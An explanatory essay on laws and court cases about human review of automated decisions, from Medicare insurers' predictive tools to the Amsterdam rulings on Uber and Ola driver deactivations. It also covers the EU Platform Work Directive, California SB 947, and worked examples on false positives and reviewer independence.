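Medical Xpress (2023) reported that Medicare would begin restricting insurers' use of predictive tools in 2024. Under the federal rule, a Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, and a suitably qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. Guidance from February 2024, which covers almost exactly the situation in the lawsuit, allows an insurer to use software to predict the length of a stay but not to end payment based on the prediction alone.

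The rule gives a patient like Lokken a better argument on appeal, because the insurer has to consider his therapist's notes, but it does not give the therapist or the treating doctor authority over payment. An insurer can still use a prediction to decide when to reassess someone, and the rule does not specifically forbid targets tied to predictions. It changes who decides in practice only if the reviewer has the time and freedom to disagree with the prediction.

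California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further on paper. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; software may not. Insurers must also ensure that their software uses data about the individual patient, not only data about groups. But UnitedHealth says its doctors already make every refusal, and a company that works this way might have to change little. The law also would not have helped most of the *Lokken* plaintiffs, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage.

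Other states followed in 2025. Texas barred automated systems from making any part of a decision to refuse care as unnecessary. Arizona required an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This rule comes closest to requiring that the doctor have real authority, but it is hard to enforce without evidence of how long the doctor spent on each review and how often the doctor disagreed with the recommendation. Potter describes a separate lawsuit in which plaintiffs allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna used software to refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

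In January 2026, Medicare began its own trial of AI-assisted approval, called WISeR, for patients outside Medicare Advantage in six states. Traditional Medicare has rarely required advance approval, with about one review a year for every hundred members, by Potter's figures. The trial covers selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and knee operations, but not nursing home stays. Technology companies review the requests with the help of AI and earn a share of the money Medicare saves on care it does not pay for. A licensed clinician working for the company must make any recommendation to refuse payment.

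## Drivers dismissed by software and the right to human review

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for fraud. Two had driven in London, one in Birmingham and one in Lisbon. In October 2020, they told a court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, that they had no way to appeal. Medicare patients, by contrast, can appeal to reviewers outside their insurer when it stops paying for a nursing home.

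The clinicians and judges in earlier cases received a machine's output about somebody else and could try to override it. A ride-hailing driver is the subject of the software's decision and can only ask someone with more power to reverse it.

### How software manages drivers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning jobs, rating workers, setting their pay and removing them. A ride-hailing app offers the driver trips, sets the fare, collects passengers' ratings and checks the driver's behaviour for signs of fraud. If something looks wrong, the company can deactivate the account, which stops the driver from working.

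*FareShare* (2025), a paper on American drivers, reports that Uber and Lyft announce deactivations by pop-up, text message or email. The usual grounds are safety complaints, problems with documents or background checks, and doubts about who is using the account. The companies have not set clear thresholds for these violations, so drivers may not know how close they are to losing their work. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

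### Article 22 and the four drivers

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that a company may still automate such a decision if the person has consented or if a contract with them makes it necessary. The person can then give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

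Uber told one London driver that it had detected irregular trips linked to fraud, and accused the other London driver of using software to manipulate the app. It accused the Birmingham driver of repeated improper use and the Lisbon driver of "irregular activities". All four denied fraud, according to their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (2020). The union said that Uber had shown them no evidence and had never complained to the police. It also said that Uber's guidelines defined fraud to include declining trips and logging out to wait for higher fares. If so, some of what Uber called fraud would be what another employer might call poor performance, or an attempt by a driver to earn more.

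Uber gave a very different account of how it made its decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes software that applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and passed its findings to a risk team, whose staff had to consider other facts before confirming fraud. Two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. In principle this protected drivers well, because either employee could keep the account open by disagreeing.

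In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's dismissals of the drivers were not solely automated, largely because the drivers had not disputed what Uber said about its risk team. Dutch civil courts treat an undisputed statement as proven. The court did order Uber to show two of the drivers the personal data behind its decisions to dismiss them.

A month later the same court published a judgment ordering Uber to reinstate six other drivers, whose dismissals it called solely automated. Uber, which said it had not known about the case, did not appear in court, so nobody argued its side. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* describes one of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla. Uber accused him of sharing his account after the app detected sign-in attempts from two places. London's transport authority then revoked his private hire licence,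 so he could not drive for Uber's competitors either. A London magistrates' court restored the licence, concluding that there had been no investigation and criticising the authority's readiness to accept Uber's evidence.

### What the appeal court found missing

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the original four drivers. It found that their dismissals were solely automated, although Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case. Uber had not explained how those staff influenced the decisions or what qualifications and knowledge they had. There was no evidence that anyone had asked the three drivers for their side of the story. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there was also no example of the risk team speaking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent.

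The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Worker Info Exchange, *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber*, 2023). Uber's staff formally had authority over each dismissal, but Uber could not prove that they had it in practice. The court did not find that staff had left the files unopened.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an in-person interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. An interview lets a driver explain facts missing from the software's data, but it does not show that the interviewer listened or that the decision was right. The ruling concerned how Uber had made its decisions, and it did not establish whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud or how often the software was wrong.

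The fourth driver also had no right to an explanation of the software, because the dismissal was not solely automated. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this result because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds a short interview helps drivers but may also take away their right to know why the software flagged them.

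Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review". It added that the ruling covered only a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.

### Pay, trade secrets and the fight over explanations

Drivers for Ola, a similar company, had more success at first. Ola's software deducted money from their pay when it classed a ride as invalid. In 2021 the district court held that these deductions significantly affected drivers and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria so that drivers could check them. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a European court had recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

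The 2023 appeal rulings went further, requiring Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores", and Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set fares and allocate trips. The court reasoned that Uber's system determines a driver's income because it sets the fare for every passenger, though any one fare may make little difference.

Both companies argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets, and Uber added that they would help people evade its fraud checks. The second concern is reasonable, because a driver who learns exactly which pattern triggers a flag could avoid it. But the court found it disproportionate to withhold everything, and required Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their general weight. A company could tell Abdalla that two sign-ins had triggered the accusation without publishing the rule for detecting them.

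In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation they had won the right to. Uber had sent more information about its human review, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the logic of the software. The penalty had reached €584,000, or 146 days at €4,000 a day, according to the App Drivers & Couriers Union's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The judge thought that Uber might be withholding the information deliberately to protect its business model.

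Drivers from across Europe have since filed a collective claim in Amsterdam over the software that sets their pay, as the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for breaching the GDPR, after a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered 2018 to 2022. The authority found that during that time Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently remove those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case and described a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions in *Automated decisions* (2026).

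Uber plans to appeal and says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions were usually brief, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026). In cases of suspected fraud, the authority objected only to temporary suspensions, whereas the Amsterdam drivers had lost their accounts permanently. The fine therefore does not settle whether the risk team's reviews of permanent dismissals were meaningful.

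### The Platform Work Directive

Article 22 leaves a gap for decisions that software mostly prepares and a person signs. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, closes much of that gap for people who work through apps. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also demand an explanation of any significant decision that software took or supported, so they would not first have to prove that no human was involved.

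A worker who disagrees with a decision can request a review, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Platforms must also employ enough people with the training and authority to oversee and override their software, and may not punish them for doing so. California's AB 2575 would have given health workers similar protection from punishment.

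These rules bind companies in a member state only once that state has written them into national law. According to Haász (2026), four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and most of them must still rely on the GDPR, which applies without national legislation.

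### California's SB 947

California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers ordinary workplaces as well as technology companies. From 1 July 2027, employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on software. If they rely primarily on software, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the software's output or other relevant information. If that person cannot corroborate the decision, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

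Employers must tell workers about the software's role when they tell them about the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the notice must confirm that a person reviewed the decision and name someone the worker can contact. Workers can also get a description of the data about them that the software used. The Labor Commissioner can seek a $500 penalty, though this would have little effect on a large company. The Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which might have more effect.

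| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | Taken or supported by software | Discipline and dismissal based solely or primarily on software |
| Human role | Intervenes if the worker asks, where automation is allowed | Must decide to suspend or close an account | Must corroborate the decision if software is the primary basis |
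| If the worker objects | Can contest the decision | Gets a written reply within two weeks | Can contact a named person and request data |

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He agreed that careless use of such software could harm workers, but objected that the bill required businesses to give notice even when they used innocuous tools, and that it restricted employers too broadly. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed it as costly and too broad. SB 947 addresses part of Newsom's objection by requiring notice only after an employer has relied primarily on software to punish or dismiss someone.

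Employers can still complain that the law covers too much. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, calls the definition of automated systems very broad because it includes data analytics that merely help a person decide. The law also has no exemption for small firms. A shop that dismissed a cashier mainly because a program reported suspicious refunds would have to get someone to corroborate the report, give written notice and be able to provide the data. That is a real burden for a small shop, though checking the refunds before dismissing the cashier seems a modest requirement.

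A more serious weakness is that the reviewer may use the same data as the software. A manager who checks a flag against the data that produced it could count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists sometimes did when they saw an AI's prediction.

### Can people do the job these laws give them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the researcher Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way those policies require, because they accept bad algorithmic advice through automation bias and reject good advice for poor reasons. He also argues that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems seem safe to adopt and by shifting responsibility onto the people who are supposed to catch the mistakes. Of the 19 policies he discusses that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 give people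 a right to human intervention afterwards.

The bail study supports Green's first claim, since most judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. The Amsterdam litigation supports the second, since Uber defeated the drivers' Article 22 claim in 2021 by describing its risk team, although nobody had tested how well the team worked.

However, reviewing an appeal can be easier than overseeing every decision. A reviewer who talks to a dismissed driver can get information on the exact point in dispute that the software never had, whereas the bail judges worked mainly from a written report. Abdalla might have been able to explain the two sign-ins, and his phone records might have confirmed his explanation. Such evidence could be more like Meehl's broken leg than a recruiter's impression from an interview.

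A reviewer also does not have to be more accurate than the software overall. Suppose that wrongly dismissing a driver does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping one. By the threshold given earlier for overrides, the reviewer should reinstate any driver who has more than a 25% chance of being innocent, even if the software is usually right.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then have a say. This is better than abolishing human review, which would leave dismissed drivers with nobody to appeal to. But private companies do not answer to voters, so a regulator would have to demand the evidence from them.

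### How often reviews change the outcome

There is little direct evidence on how often human reviewers save a worker's job. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures cover everyone who reported a deactivation, not just people who appealed, so they avoid some of the selection bias in UnitedHealth's appeal figures. But they rely on workers' own accounts and do not show whether a human reviewer cleared the workers. Some workers who were never cleared may also have been innocent but given up.

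Even very accurate software could wrongly flag many drivers for fraud. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's 100,000 drivers commit fraud, and that the software catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest drivers. It would classify 98.9% of drivers correctly, but it would flag 900 guilty drivers and 990 innocent ones. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, more than half of those dismissed would be innocent.

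The share of flags that reviewers reverse is a poor measure of their skill by itself. A 5% reversal rate could mean that the software was wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewers caught every mistake, or that it was wrong in half of them and the reviewers caught one mistake in ten. A company could test reviewers by giving them old cases in which later evidence had established the truth, without telling them which cases these were, and counting how many they got right.

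### What a reviewer needs

The appeal court's reasons in the Uber case suggest that reviewers must be able to change a decision, know enough to judge it, and have more information than the file the software produced. The easiest way to get more information is to hear from the driver. A driver can respond usefully only to a specific accusation, so the company has to explain the accusation before the review.

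Reviewers also need time. In the invented example above, spending five minutes on each of the 1,890 flags would take about 158 hours, and spending an hour on each would take 1,890 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. Assigning two reviewers to every case, for an hour each, would take about two full-time employees, which a company with 100,000 drivers could surely afford.

A second reviewer helps only if the two judge independently. Suppose that each recognises 60% of false accusations and that either can stop the dismissal. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch:

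1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

If the second employee copies the first, the two together still catch 60% of errors. Uber's rule that both employees had to agree could therefore have added strong protection or none, depending on whether the second judged the case independently. Reviewers also need to be free from pressure to uphold dismissals. A bonus for closing cases quickly, or a manager who questions every reinstatement, could make them as reluctant to reverse the software as the nurses who feared discipline for ignoring an alert.

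Human reviewers need the power to overturn dismissals that follow from the company's rules, as well as those caused by software errors. When a driver is dismissed because their average rating fell below the minimum, the software has probably calculated the average correctly, but the driver may object that passengers gave low ratings because of traffic or prejudice. A reviewer who can check only the calculation will uphold these dismissals even if the ratings were unfair.

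Reversing a decision may also mean undoing its effects outside the company. Reopening Abdalla's account would not have restored the licence he lost because of Uber's accusation. A driver who wins an appeal can still be unable to work unless the company also has to correct what it told the licensing authority.

Even a fair review can come too late to prevent lost income. A suspended driver who normally earns €600 a week loses €1,200 while waiting two weeks for a reply. If a flag suggests that a stranger is using the account, the company has good reason to suspend it before investigating, because passengers could be in danger. A slowly falling average rating is rarely that urgent, so a reviewer could hear from the driver before the company suspends the account.
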